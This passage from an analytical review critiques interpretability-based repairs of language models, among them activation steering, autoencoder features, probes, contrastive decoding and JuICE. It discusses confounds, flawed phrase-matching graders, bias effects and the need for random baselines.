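In Steerling, the best result with hazard concepts came from switching them off, and random concepts did about as well. The autoencoder features changed no verdicts. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated. But the method also replaces the residual stream with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, which should have changed a few answers, so a fault in the code is also possible. Only the strong vectors corrected clearly more verdicts than they made wrong, and even the best left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected.

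Basu and colleagues conclude that models have near-perfect knowledge that current methods cannot turn into action. Both claims are less certain than they sound. The probe already scored 0.96 at the lowest layer, so it probably relied largely on the wording of the message. The cases also came from two sources. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages, so a probe that only recognised the source would score about 0.83.

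Many of the errors may not have been errors either, because the program that checked the replies searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better version of the program, Qwen's measured detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, so about half of the "missed" hazards needed no correction. The study is good evidence that a high probe score doesn't guarantee a successful repair. It is weaker evidence about competition, because nobody showed that a mechanism for recognising hazards was active but outweighed in the remaining cases.

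### What a successful repair proves

A repair may release an answer that the model had already worked out, supply the answer from outside, or shift a general bias. Suppose a model has to say whether an object appears in each of 100 pictures, 50 of which contain it. The model says "yes" to 30 of the pictures with the object and 2 of those without it, so it is right 78 times. Adding a constant to the logit of "yes" might raise these numbers to 42 and 6. The model would then be right 86 times, although the change used no information about any picture.

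Something like this seems to have happened with contrastive decoding in models that process images. The method subtracts the output of a run on a degraded picture or a misleading prompt. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) attributes the method's gains on yes/no questions to a one-way push toward "yes" that happened to balance the answers on certain datasets. Forcing the balance of answers to change worked about as well. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, found that a probe could tell from layer 8 onward whether the object was present. But the correction from the best-known version, which adds noise to the picture, separated false "yes" answers from true ones with a score of only 0.52. Another version pushed both kinds toward "yes".

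Damage to correct answers is therefore the first thing to check, including in cases where the opposite answer is right. Basu and colleagues don't report how many harmless messages Qwen flagged after steering. If the strong vector just made the model more likely to flag any message, the model would catch some hazards it had previously missed and miss few it had previously caught, which matches their results.

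Whether an intervention helps also depends on how accurate the model already is. If it corrects a share *f* of errors and makes a share *s* of right answers wrong, it raises accuracy only when the model's accuracy is below *f*/(*f* + *s*). The strong vector corrected 24% of errors and made 6% of right answers wrong, so its limit is about 80%. If those rates stayed the same, a model that already caught 90% of hazards would do worse with it.

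A repair should also work on new inputs. Basu and colleagues tested their vectors on the same hazards they had used to compute them, which favours the method. JuICE does better on new inputs, but its gains carry over only partly. When Li, Chen and Tong reworded the prompts, Llama-3-8B's accuracy under both kinds of conflict fell from 84% to 85% with the original wording to about 71%. For the tests of reliance on the prompt, they used proverbs with altered endings to choose the heads. JuICE raised accuracy on such proverbs from 24.5% to 75.4%, but on NQ-Swap only from 18.5% to 35.3%.

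Comparing a correction with a random change of the same size shows whether the choice of component or direction mattered. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrastive correction with random noise of similar size, the models' image captions scored as well or better. Most of the original gain had come from the rule that excludes improbable tokens, which makes random sampling behave more like greedy decoding. Li, Chen and Tong report no test of JuICE with randomly chosen heads.

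Prompting is the natural alternative, since it needs no access to the model's activations. The instruction in the JuICE comparison was a weak baseline because the six models were base versions that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, by contrast, a similar instruction prevented most of GPT-5.5's false answers. A good prompt can make an internal repair unnecessary, but it can't show which components control the answer, because new wording changes the input to every component at once.
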